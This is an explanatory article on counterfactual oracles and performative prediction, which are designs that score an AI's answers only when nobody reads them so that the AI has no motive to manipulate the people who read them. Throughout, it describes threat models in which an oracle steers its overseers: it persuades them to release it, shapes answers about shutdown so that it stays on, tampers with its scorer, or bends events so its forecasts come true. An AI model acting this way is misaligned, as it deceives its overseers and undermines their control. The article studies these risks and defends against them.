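# Counterfactual oracles: AI answers that are scored only when nobody reads them

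## Why would an AI that only answers questions try to influence its readers?

A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI that earns reward for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the design as a way to get useful answers from a system that may be far more intelligent than the people who consult it. For example, the people in charge of an AI system, its overseers, might be considering whether to shut it down and want to know the consequences, such as which services would stop working and how long repairs would take. The system may know more about this than anyone on the staff, so they ask it. But its answer will help decide whether it keeps running, and the overseers may be unable to tell an honest answer from one shaped to sway them.

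### The channel that stays open

An oracle is an AI whose only intended way of affecting the world is to answer questions. It has no network connection and controls no machinery, and its answers appear on a screen. Its builders try to close every other route to the outside, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume for the sake of argument that the builders succeed completely. The oracle can still affect the world through its answers, because people read them in order to act on them. If it knew enough about its readers, it could use an answer to threaten or bribe them, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release much later.

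There is little direct evidence on how likely an oracle is to succeed in manipulating its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays the confined oracle and tries to talk a supervisor into letting it out, and succeeds surprisingly often. Role-play between volunteers is weak evidence, and they do not rely on it. They concede that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people, and they deliberately assume the worst because a design that works against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also work against a weaker one.

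### Paying for accuracy

The obvious remedy is to reward the oracle only for being right. Statisticians' standard tool for this is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its highest expected score when it reports what it believes.

Squared error is the simplest example. The forecaster reports a probability of rain tomorrow, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the average to 0.25. For any report x, the average is 0.21 + (x − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather and is the same for every report, while the squared term is zero only for the honest report of 70%.

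Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts, as is true of rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper that states this assumption explicitly. (A "performative" prediction is one that influences what it predicts.) The assumption fails for the overseers' question, because the answer they read changes what they do, and that changes what happens.

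Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast moves the true chance halfway toward the forecasted value. Chan (2022) gives a formula for this kind of shift in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The figures below are calculated from that formula, leaving out a penalty for misreporting that Chan also models.

| Report | Expected penalty if the report has no effect | True chance after the report pulls it halfway | Expected penalty then |
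|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 85% | 0.15 |

When a forecast can't affect the event, the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. But when publishing the forecast changes the event's probability, the penalty falls steadily as the reported probability rises, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100%, even though it doesn't believe the event is certain. That report is still 15 points too high after the event's probability has shifted to 85%. The forecaster could have avoided this error by publishing 70%, which would have remained exactly right.

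Another proper rule would not help. Chan proves that in this model, certainties aside, the honest report is not even a local optimum under any strictly proper rule (one where only the honest report gets the best expected score when the report doesn't affect the event) unless the starting chance is exactly 50%. A small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty curve is flat at its lowest point, but it shifts the event toward the outcome that scores better, so some exaggeration improves the expected score. Even the fine for misreporting, however large, only shrinks the distortion.

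### Forecasts that make themselves true

Social scientists were debating how predictions affect outcomes long before anyone scored an AI's answers. A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the rumour true. (Merton's own definition is narrower, and requires the belief to be false at the start.) A self-defeating prediction helps to prevent what it predicts, as when a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads officials to impose distancing, which prevents the rise. Merton thought this feedback was unique to human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not affect its orbit.

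Researchers have disputed whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Two papers of 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about election forecasts, argued that a correct public forecast can exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as follows. Let R(x) be the outcome when somebody publishes the forecast x, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the difference R(x) − x is zero or higher at x = 0 and zero or lower at x = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero somewhere, and a forecast at that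 point comes true after publication.

The condition about jumps matters to overseers because a shutdown is a yes-or-no step. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid example in which officials impose distancing exactly when the forecast chance of a wave exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. A forecast of 60% therefore ensures that there is no wave, and a forecast of 40% ensures that there is one, so no forecast can be right. Overseers who act on a fixed threshold could likewise leave an oracle with no correct answer.

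In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gets round such gaps by letting the forecaster randomise and requiring only that its errors average out across a chosen set of tests. Such forecasts always exist, and algorithms can find them efficiently, but they can be worthless. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasting 50% and slightly above 50%. The wave would then come half the time, and the forecasts would match the outcomes on average, but nobody would learn anything from them.

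The 1954 argument establishes that a correct forecast exists when reactions are smooth, but a forecaster trying to maximise its score generally would not publish it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for the readers' reaction, exactly three forecasts are still accurate after readers react: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI is scored by squared error, however, its best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Publishing that forecast makes the chance of a run 94.6% and the expected penalty 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the perfectly accurate forecast of 10%. The AI scores better this way only because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than whether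 a bank that will probably survive does so.

The example reflects a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that stays correct once published, except when it predicts an outcome with certainty. In their simulations with a squared-error scoring rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. When a question has only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can build scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a correct one as they like. The paper proves that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

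All of this assumes that people react to a machine's predictions. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested that in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, with 1,305 participants across four studies. In the basic task, each participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first box held a sure dollar. The second held three dollars if a predictor had foreseen that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Participants chose without seeing the prediction. When the predictor was supposedly an AI, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what was in the second box.

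In the last of the four studies, a separate group of 201 people played five rounds against predictions that never changed. The accuracy of those predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour moved toward them. Naito and Shirado interpret the rise as self-fulfilment. But it came from the participants whose supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Those people found the second box empty every time, so their behaviour probably changed partly because of the payoff, which the prediction determined, and not only because of the prediction's authority.

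### Two reasons to steer a reader

The forecaster in the bank example aims only to score well. This gives it an incentive to make the world fit its answer, and the same incentive arises wherever somebody scores published predictions against what then happens. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts stock prices. If enough people trust its forecast that a share will be worthless in a week, the forecast can bankrupt the company and earn the system full reward.

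Armstrong and O'Rourke concentrate on a different incentive, which is to gain freedom or control through the reader. In their model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs have no further consequences, but at least one leads to the oracle's release through its effect on the people who read it. Release brings the highest reward available, so a system that maximises reward will pick that output whatever the question was and whether or not the answer is true.

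Overseers have to worry about both the incentive to score well and the incentive to stay on, and the two can favor different answers. Suppose they ask how likely a serious outage is next month, and outages are easier to predict with the AI system off. An oracle that gains only from its score may do best with an answer that gets it shut down, provided the answer also matches what happens afterward. An oracle that gains from staying on does best with whatever answer keeps it on, however inaccurate. Overseers who look only for signs of self-preservation would miss distortion caused by the score.

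### An effect without a stake

One way to counter an AI's incentive to stay on is to give it shutdown indifference, which means it expects the same utility (the quantity it maximises) whether or not its overseers shut it down. It then has no reason to influence their choice. Indifference alone does not make the AI informative, so something else must reward it for answering carefully.

The counterfactual oracle is an attempt to reward careful answers without giving the AI a motive to influence its readers. It relies on the difference between affecting a decision and having a stake in it. An answer affects a decision if a different answer would have led to a different decision. The AI has a stake if its reward depends on which decision is made. Many people affect decisions in which they have no stake. For example, a surveyor who finds damp in a cellar may cause the buyers to withdraw, but receives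 the same fee whether or not they do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design is meant to put the oracle in the surveyor's position. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero, whatever they do next. The answer is scored only when a chance event has hidden it from everyone. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram in which the actual world, where people read and react to the answer, has no influence on the oracle's reward. The oracle then gains nothing by bankrupting the company or persuading people to release it.

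The answer still changes what readers do, and it should. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. Heitzig prefers a different design, which requires answers that stay true once announced and doesn't let the oracle choose among them. Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind questions such as a company's future profits, and do not discuss what an oracle could tell people about its own shutdown. If their design were applied to that case, overseers would get an account of the consequences of shutdown from a system that gets no reward for alarming or reassuring them, though the account could still alarm them into leaving the system on.

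## How does scoring only unread answers remove the incentive?

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a simpler design that fails, in which the operators switch the oracle off as soon as it has produced an answer, before anyone reads it. The oracle then gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its episode (one question, its answer, and any scoring of that answer) is over before they react. But it also gains nothing by being right, so it has no reason to give a useful answer. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early switch-off and adds a small chance that a machine will score the answer and nobody will read it.

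### One question from start to finish

An episode runs as follows.

1. Somebody asks the oracle for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle outputs a number, o.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability ε, the erasure rate, the result is an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off. Only then do people read the answer, and they can act on it however they like.
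5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, takes the true value of F from a source that the designers chose in advance, and pays the oracle according to its accuracy. Then the episode ends.

If 1 in 100 answers is erased, for example, people read the other 99, and the oracle's entire reward comes from the one they never see. The switch-off in step 4 happens in every episode where people read the answer, and it is separate from any decision by overseers to shut an AI system down permanently.

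The oracle has to choose its answer without access to the result of the draw. If it had access, then whenever people were going to read the answer, every possible output would earn zero and the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate. Without access, it has to prepare every answer as if a machine might score it, which also benefits people when they read the answers that aren't scored.

### Why the best answer describes the unread outcome

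Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

E stands for the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule. Read episodes contribute nothing to the average, so the expected reward for an answer o is

P(E | o) × E[S(F, o) | E, o]

The first factor is the chance of an erasure given that answer, and the second is the answer's average score in erased episodes. The oracle's best answer follows from this expression under four assumptions.

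The draw must be independent of the answer. The chance of an erasure is then ε whatever the oracle outputs, and since ε multiplies every answer's expected score equally, it doesn't affect which answer is best. If the oracle could influence the draw, it could raise its expected score without being more accurate. Under squared error, for instance, scores are penalties, so an erased episode scores zero at best, and the oracle would gain by making erasures less likely, however inaccurate its answers were. If scores were positive, it would gain by making erasures more likely.

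Nobody may read the answer in an erased episode. If nobody reads it, nobody reacts to it, and the value of F is the same whatever the oracle wrote. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). This restores the condition under which proper scoring rules reward honesty. The oracle's best answer is therefore

o = E(F | E)

which is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads its answer. With squared error, the expected penalty in an erased episode is the variance of F plus (o − E(F | E))², the same split as in the rain example. Staff also have to resist repeating the question after an erasure. If they put it to a second oracle and read that answer, the first oracle's best prediction describes a world in which they have read the second one's.

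The scorer must be accurate and impossible to manipulate. The derivation treats the value in the scorer's records as the true value of F, so an oracle that could alter those records would score higher by changing them than by predicting F. Even without manipulation, a scorer that relies on a poor source can make the answers worse, because the quality of the answers people read depends on how accurately the unread ones are scored.

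Finally, the oracle must have an episodic goal, meaning it values only its score in the current episode. The calculation above covers only that episode's reward. If the oracle also valued reward in later episodes, it could have a reason to influence today's readers, who might decide what happens in those episodes.

Under these assumptions, the oracle gains no reward by manipulating its readers. Suppose some message would persuade them to release the oracle. In a read episode, the message may well succeed, but the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. In an erased episode, nobody reads the message, and the scorer compares it with the outcome like any other answer. The message therefore lowers the oracle's expected reward unless it is also the most accurate prediction.

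### Scoring rules that differ only in what the oracle cannot change

Many scoring rules will do for S. Armstrong and O'Rourke build them from a function g whose graph curves upward, using the formula

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. The formula describes the straight line that touches the curve at the reported value. The expected score is the height of that line at m, the value the oracle really expects. Because the curve bends upward, every such line lies below it except at the point of contact. The line is therefore highest at m when it touches the curve there, which means reporting m.

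Taking g(o) = o² gives F² − (F − o)², which is the squared-error penalty plus F². The oracle cannot affect F² when nobody reads its answer, so adding it to the penalty does not change the best answer in an erased episode.

Such extra terms matter once the oracle can influence them. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question in which the oracle chooses what to predict, by naming the most likely value of some variable and giving the probability of that value. They show that the oracle will name the right value if g is increasing as well as upward-curving. As an example not taken from their paper, suppose three firms are bidding for a contract and have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. With g(o) = o², naming the favourite earns an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for the others. With the plain squared-error penalty, the expected scores are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the oracle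 does best by naming the firm least likely to win. It would then give an honest probability for the wrong firm, because an outsider's failure is easier to predict than a favourite's success. Hiding the answer doesn't correct this mistake, because the oracle would make it whether or not anyone read the answer.

### Twenty-six companies

To show how the erased and read outcomes can differ, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, took a company's identity as input, and output its predicted profit. In erased episodes, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so the first company made 25 and the last made nothing. In read episodes, investors and consumers reacted to the prediction, and the profit was 70% of the company's erased-episode profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network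 learned only from erased episodes.

For the company with a baseline profit of 6, a fully trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. This is exactly right if nobody reads the prediction, but if people do read it, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on the predictions people read would predict 10.5 instead, because a prediction o would produce a profit of 4.2 + 0.6o, and the two are equal at 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not train an oracle of this kind. The last column of the table follows from their formula, with squared error as the score.

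| Profit if nobody reads | Counterfactual oracle's prediction | Profit after people read it | Prediction of an oracle that is scored when people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

During training, the network's squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in read episodes. The formula implies a lasting gap of 30% of the baseline. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error in read episodes settles at about 19. More training would not reduce it, because the network is rewarded only for accuracy in erased episodes, where its error is already zero. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because, once people have read the answer, a world in which they never learned it is the wrong one to describe.

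A system can reach 10.5 without intending to, and without planning or understanding its readers. Suppose a simple learner published 6, the profit turned out to be 7.8, and it published 7.8 next time. The profit would then be 8.88, then about 9.53, and the predictions would keep climbing toward 10.5. This feedback can lead a system trained on read episodes to a self-fulfilling prediction, and training only on erased episodes removes it.

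The choice of scoring rule also matters much more when people read the scored answers. For the same company, the rule F² − (F − o)² gives a score of 8.4o + 0.2o² in a read episode. This score rises without limit as o grows, so the oracle would do best by predicting the largest profit it could express. In erased episodes, the best prediction is 6 under both rules.

The experiment provides limited evidence about safety. The network had no way to threaten or persuade anyone, and since it received no feedback from read episodes, it could hardly have learned to predict anything except the erased outcomes. The results illustrate which predictions are rewarded, but they don't test whether a system that could manipulate people would refrain from doing so.

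### Cutting one arrow at a time

A causal influence diagram can show the same argument. It has a node for each decision an agent makes, each reward it receives, and each relevant fact about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it chooses. In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people read the answer and react. Another runs from the world to the reward, because the outcome determines whether the answer was right. Together, these arrows form a path along which the system can earn reward by changing the world.

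Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analyse the counterfactual oracle in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. In their version, a biased coin selects one of two modes after somebody submits the question. In "read mode", people read the answer, and the reward is zero whether or not the answer is correct. In "reward mode", nobody reads the answer, and a machine later gives a reward of 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. These modes correspond to read and erased episodes, respectively.

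| | Does the answer affect the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode | Yes | No |
| Reward mode | No | Yes |

Each mode removes a different part of the path from the answer, through the world, to the reward. In read mode the reward is constant, so no arrows lead into it. In reward mode the reward still depends on the world, but the answer no longer affects the world. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues conclude that the system is unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

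This wording depends on a broad definition of incentive. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say an agent has an "intervention incentive" whenever it could get more reward by setting some variable to any value it liked, even if it has no means of doing so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that this overstates what drives an agent's behaviour. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, although none of its moves can make that happen. The paper proposes a narrower definition that counts only what the agent can influence through its decision.

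In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) develop the narrower idea as an "instrumental control incentive". Applied to the oracle, their test supposes that it gives one answer while the world develops as if it had given another. If some substitute answer would change the oracle's expected reward, the oracle can gain or lose through its effect on the world. Otherwise, it has no instrumental reason to steer. They prove that a diagram allows this kind of incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision, through the variable in question, to the reward. Neither of the oracle's modes has such a path through the world, so by this definition neither has the incentive.

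The theorem guarantees that if the diagram has no path, no choice of probabilities or rewards that fits it can create the incentive. A path means only that at least one such choice creates the incentive, so the actual system may not have it. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and their conclusions hold only if the arrows are right. If a supposedly erased answer leaked to a trader, for example, the reward-mode diagram would need an arrow from the answer to the world, which would complete the path again.

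Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that every optimal strategy may affect a variable in the same way even when that variable doesn't help earn reward. In the company example, the counterfactual oracle always predicts 6 and readers always raise the profit to 7.8, but the rise doesn't increase the oracle's reward.

The approach also applies to systems other than oracles. Everitt, Carey and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward when a user clicks. The system may gain by making the user's opinions more extreme, if that makes the clicks easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then earns nothing, provided the model predicts how the user would have behaved without the earlier posts. An oracle needs no such model, because erased episodes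 show directly what happens when nobody reads the answer.

### Both worlds in one picture

Drawing the two modes separately keeps the path test from flagging a possible incentive that the reward formula rules out. A single ordinary diagram that includes the coin must contain both arrows, since each is active for one result of the toss. It would therefore show a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward, even though the two arrows are never active together.

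In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues instead use a twin network, a kind of diagram that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one by taking a causal model of the real world and making a second copy for the hypothetical world. The copies share unobserved background causes, so they differ only in the change under consideration and its consequences.

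For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the background causes might include the quality of its products and the plans of its competitors. These are the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. In the actual world, people read the prediction and the profit is 7.8. In the hypothetical world, nobody reads it and the profit is 6. The oracle's reward depends only on the hypothetical profit, which its answer cannot affect, so it cannot increase its reward by changing what people do.

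Taken literally, this diagram describes a score that can't be calculated once people have read the prediction, because nobody can observe what the profit would have been otherwise. In an occasional episode, the prediction is erased before anyone reads it, so a machine can measure the resulting profit. Chance alone selects these episodes, which makes them a fair sample of all episodes. Their average outcome therefore equals the average that the other episodes would have had without readers, so the expectation E(F | E) is also the best answer in the twin network.

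*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the oracle's calculations. The oracle uses a model of the world to select the answer that would be most accurate if people always saw a blank screen, although in reality they see every answer. It must therefore learn how people behave after a blank screen without ever observing one. The paper suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which was equally uninformative about the current one. The paper also notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem by producing real examples.

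### What the proof assumes about the oracle

If the four assumptions hold and the scoring rule is strictly proper, reporting E(F | E) earns a higher expected reward than reporting any other number. An agent that maximises its expected reward in the episode will therefore report E(F | E), however intelligent it is.

The scoring leaves the oracle no freedom when the answer is a number, but it might leave some when the answer is written text. Two paragraphs could contain the same prediction and earn the same score while affecting their readers very differently. The reward would give the oracle no reason to choose the more manipulative wording, but no reason to avoid it either. The proof that the oracle can't gain by steering its readers therefore doesn't rule out steering that leaves its score unchanged.

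A real system might not behave like the agent in the proof. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* states the assumptions behind its diagrams. They represent an agent that "knows" the arrangement it is in, because its designers built it for that arrangement or because it learned about it in earlier training. They also treat the reward as a useful fiction, since a system whose training has finished may receive no reward while people are using it. The diagrams still predict its behaviour if it continues to act as though it were maximising the reward from training. Everitt and colleagues think this is a good way to predict the behaviour of advanced systems, but they acknowledge that it can miss problems caused by limited reasoning ability or by inputs designed to confuse the system. Experiments would be needed to find out whether training on erased episodes produces a system that fits this description.

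The assumption that the oracle's goal is episodic has drawn the most direct objection. In *Oracle paper*, an online discussion that one of the design's two authors started, a commenter imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same message, written to persuade its reader to release it. However common erasures are, somebody would eventually read the message, and the freed oracle would then collect the maximum reward. The author replied that an oracle with an episodic reward does not pursue long-term reward, and that the episode ends before anyone reads the message. When the commenter asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice", the author answered that the designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make it episodic, and that they can train the oracle episode by episode if it needs training.

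The reply is sound for an oracle whose goal its designers can write down. It is less convincing for one that learns its goals in training, since rewarding a system one episode at a time doesn't guarantee that it will value only the current episode. A participant in another online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, similarly wrote that some way is needed to ensure that the oracle cares only about the question in front of it, and that this "may be a hard problem".

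Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid relying on a finished agent with the right goal. They see earlier research on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists, and propose to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. Their main tool is consequence-invariant training, which never uses the effects of a model's deployed answers as a signal to select the model. Their safety theorem also relies on unproved assumptions, namely that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce and that training does not favour them by accident.

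## How would such an oracle be trained, and how often must its answers go unread?

Armstrong and O'Rourke specify what an oracle should be rewarded for, but a developer also needs a way to train a network to earn that reward. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) gives a procedure, which its title mostly describes. When an erasure occurs, the current episode becomes a training example, so the system learns only from answers that nobody reads.

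### Turning erasures into training examples

Dai's first ingredient is supervised training, in which a program compares the system's answer with the correct one (the label) and adjusts the network to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries things out and receives a reward that depends on what follows. Dai prefers supervised training because the program only has to measure the distance between two values, which leaves an oracle little to exploit. He later changed his mind about how much protection this gives, after a discussion of whether a capable system could tamper with the machine doing the measuring.

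The answer must also not influence the label, so it stays in protected storage until the label exists. Whoever produces the label may see the question. An accountant can know that somebody asked about a company's profits and still calculate them correctly, as long as the forecast stays hidden from everyone who could act on it.

Dai's system uses online learning, meaning it keeps learning for as long as people use it. It can therefore adjust when the world changes, though Dai warns that it might perform very badly in the meantime. A random draw picks the training episodes only after the system has answered. Dai takes the reason for this order from Paul Christiano, who calls the scheme "counterfactual oversight".

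*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by Christiano, starts from the usual practice, in which developers collect and label data, train a system on it, and then put the system to use. This can fail if the world changes and the old data no longer apply, or if the system relies on patterns that held only in the training data. A profit forecaster trained on boom years could fail in both ways. Ideally, developers would keep training the system during use, on a random sample of the cases it handles. They would label only a small fraction of cases because labels cost money.

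Counterfactual oversight extends this remedy by making the draw after the system has answered. A system that can't predict the draw can't tell which cases will be used for training. Christiano therefore argues that if it behaves well on the training cases, it must behave well on the others too.

He had in mind systems under human supervision, in which an evaluator rates a few randomly chosen decisions and the system learns to make every decision as though the evaluator might rate it. The evaluator sees the rated decisions, but nobody sees an oracle's erased answers.

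The guarantee is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 contains some serious mistake. The chance that 300 randomly erased answers include no such mistake is only about 5%, so training will probably encounter it. But if the mistake happens only once, and the erasure rate is 1%, there is a 99% chance that it happens in an answer that people read. (These figures are simple probability and do not come from Christiano.)

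Christiano thinks the full scheme is overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to pick their training cases. He uses the scheme to check an extreme case. He reasons that if a nearly watertight method exists and takes fairly few resources, people training very powerful systems will probably find some method that works, whether or not it is this one.

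### Changing the erasures or replacing them

Christiano also asked whether the counterfactual oracle needs a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that it does not. He proposed instead a system that predicts the next observation in a series. When an erasure hides its prediction, a special marker, e, goes into the record before the next observation. The system's task is always to give the best prediction for a record that ends in e, whether or not anyone will read that prediction.

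For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the record would show profits of 6 after the marker and higher profits elsewhere. A system that continues the record as though the marker had just appeared predicts 6. It still needs real erasures, because otherwise the marker would never appear and the system couldn't learn what it means. But it can also learn how companies behave from episodes in which its answer was read, since those stay in the record.

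Operators can also compare the system's predictions with and without the marker, and Armstrong suggests that the difference shows how manipulative a published prediction could be. For this company, the prediction without the marker would be 10.5, the figure that stays correct when people read it. Operators could take the gap of 4.5 as a warning that publishing a prediction would greatly affect the outcome.

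The blank-screen variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has no real erasures to learn from. The paper classifies such erasures as exploration actions, which a system takes to gather information. If an oracle never explores and wrongly infers what people would do without its answer, it will never observe an erased episode that could correct the mistake.

Medical statisticians make inferences of this kind. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* updates a prostate-cancer model to predict what would happen if no patient had surgery. Compared with a model fitted to what actually happened, the updated model put 11.6% of 709 patients in a different risk band, 7.1% in a higher one and 4.5% in a lower one. No patient had to go without surgery for the calculation, but the cohort in which nobody has surgery is hypothetical, so there were no real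 outcomes against which to check the new predictions.

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose at LawZero, a research organisation, trains on a fixed set of records, without erasures. Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not select a model by the observed or expected effects of its answers, even when choosing between saved versions of the system. For example, they may not release the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after publication, since it might have achieved that accuracy by influencing events.

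The formal definition requires a symmetry in training. If swapping future events that the Predictor's starting assumptions treat as equally likely turns one predictor into another, training must treat both predictors in exactly the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast affects the odds of each step so that any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor could use this freedom to move the counter to +10 and keep it nearby, by making a step to the right likely when the counter is below +10 and unlikely when it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, so a score for accuracy wouldn't discourage this.

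A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because its forecasts must be mirror images around zero. If it gives a 70% chance of a step to the right at −5, it must give a 70% chance of a step to the left at +5. These two forecasts pull the counter toward zero, and the definition permits that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they also acknowledge that the property is hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour. They require the property of the training process, not of every predictor produced during training, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

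Without erasures, the Predictor has to learn in some other way what effects its answers would have. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. Developers could also set up small artificial situations in which a forecast changes the outcome, and add the results to the records. The design also relies on the assumption that the causal mechanisms behind future events are already at work in the past data. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such what-if questions.

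### Learning from questions that are already settled

The easiest way to keep an answer from affecting an outcome is to ask about something that has already happened. Developers give a language model a question and information from before a cutoff date, then ask for a probability. The outcome is on record before the model answers, so the answer cannot affect the label used to score it.

Developers have trained forecasters this way on a large scale since 2025. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic true-or-false questions, along with news articles from before each prediction date. Its best system combined seven training runs and had an average squared error of 0.190 on recent questions, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster that always answers 50%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates questions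 from daily news, so the supply grows every day.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a typical training step. The model answers the same question four times, reasoning independently each time before giving a probability. Each answer gets a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the four. This is reinforcement learning, which Dai wanted to avoid, but the reward depends only on the stated probability and a settled outcome, so the model can't raise its reward by changing the event.

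The oracle could still cheat by finding out what happened. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They used several layers of filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff, since a model that found the result would learn to look up answers instead of forecasting. Training improved the model's calibration (how closely its probabilities match how often events happen) by 30 to 40% and cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The model finished slightly ahead of the much costlier Claude Opus 4.5, with an error of 0.254 against 0.256. That margin is very small for 265 questions, so the calibration gain is better evidence that the training worked.

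A related problem is that a model might be tested on an event it was trained on. *AlphaBet* (2026) guards against this by keeping any event in its main dataset from appearing in both the training and test sets. For a comparison with another forecasting system, it also used 52,183 training questions from five news outlets, all with recorded resolution dates between August 2025 and February 2026.

These forecasters have learned from events that their answers could not have affected. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such historical data can't determine how a forecaster would treat events that its answers can affect. One system might predict what will actually happen, including the effects of its answer, while another might predict what would happen if it gave no answer. On past questions the two predictions are identical, so both systems get the same training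 score, which gives no basis for favouring either. In use, their predictions would differ wherever people react to the answer.

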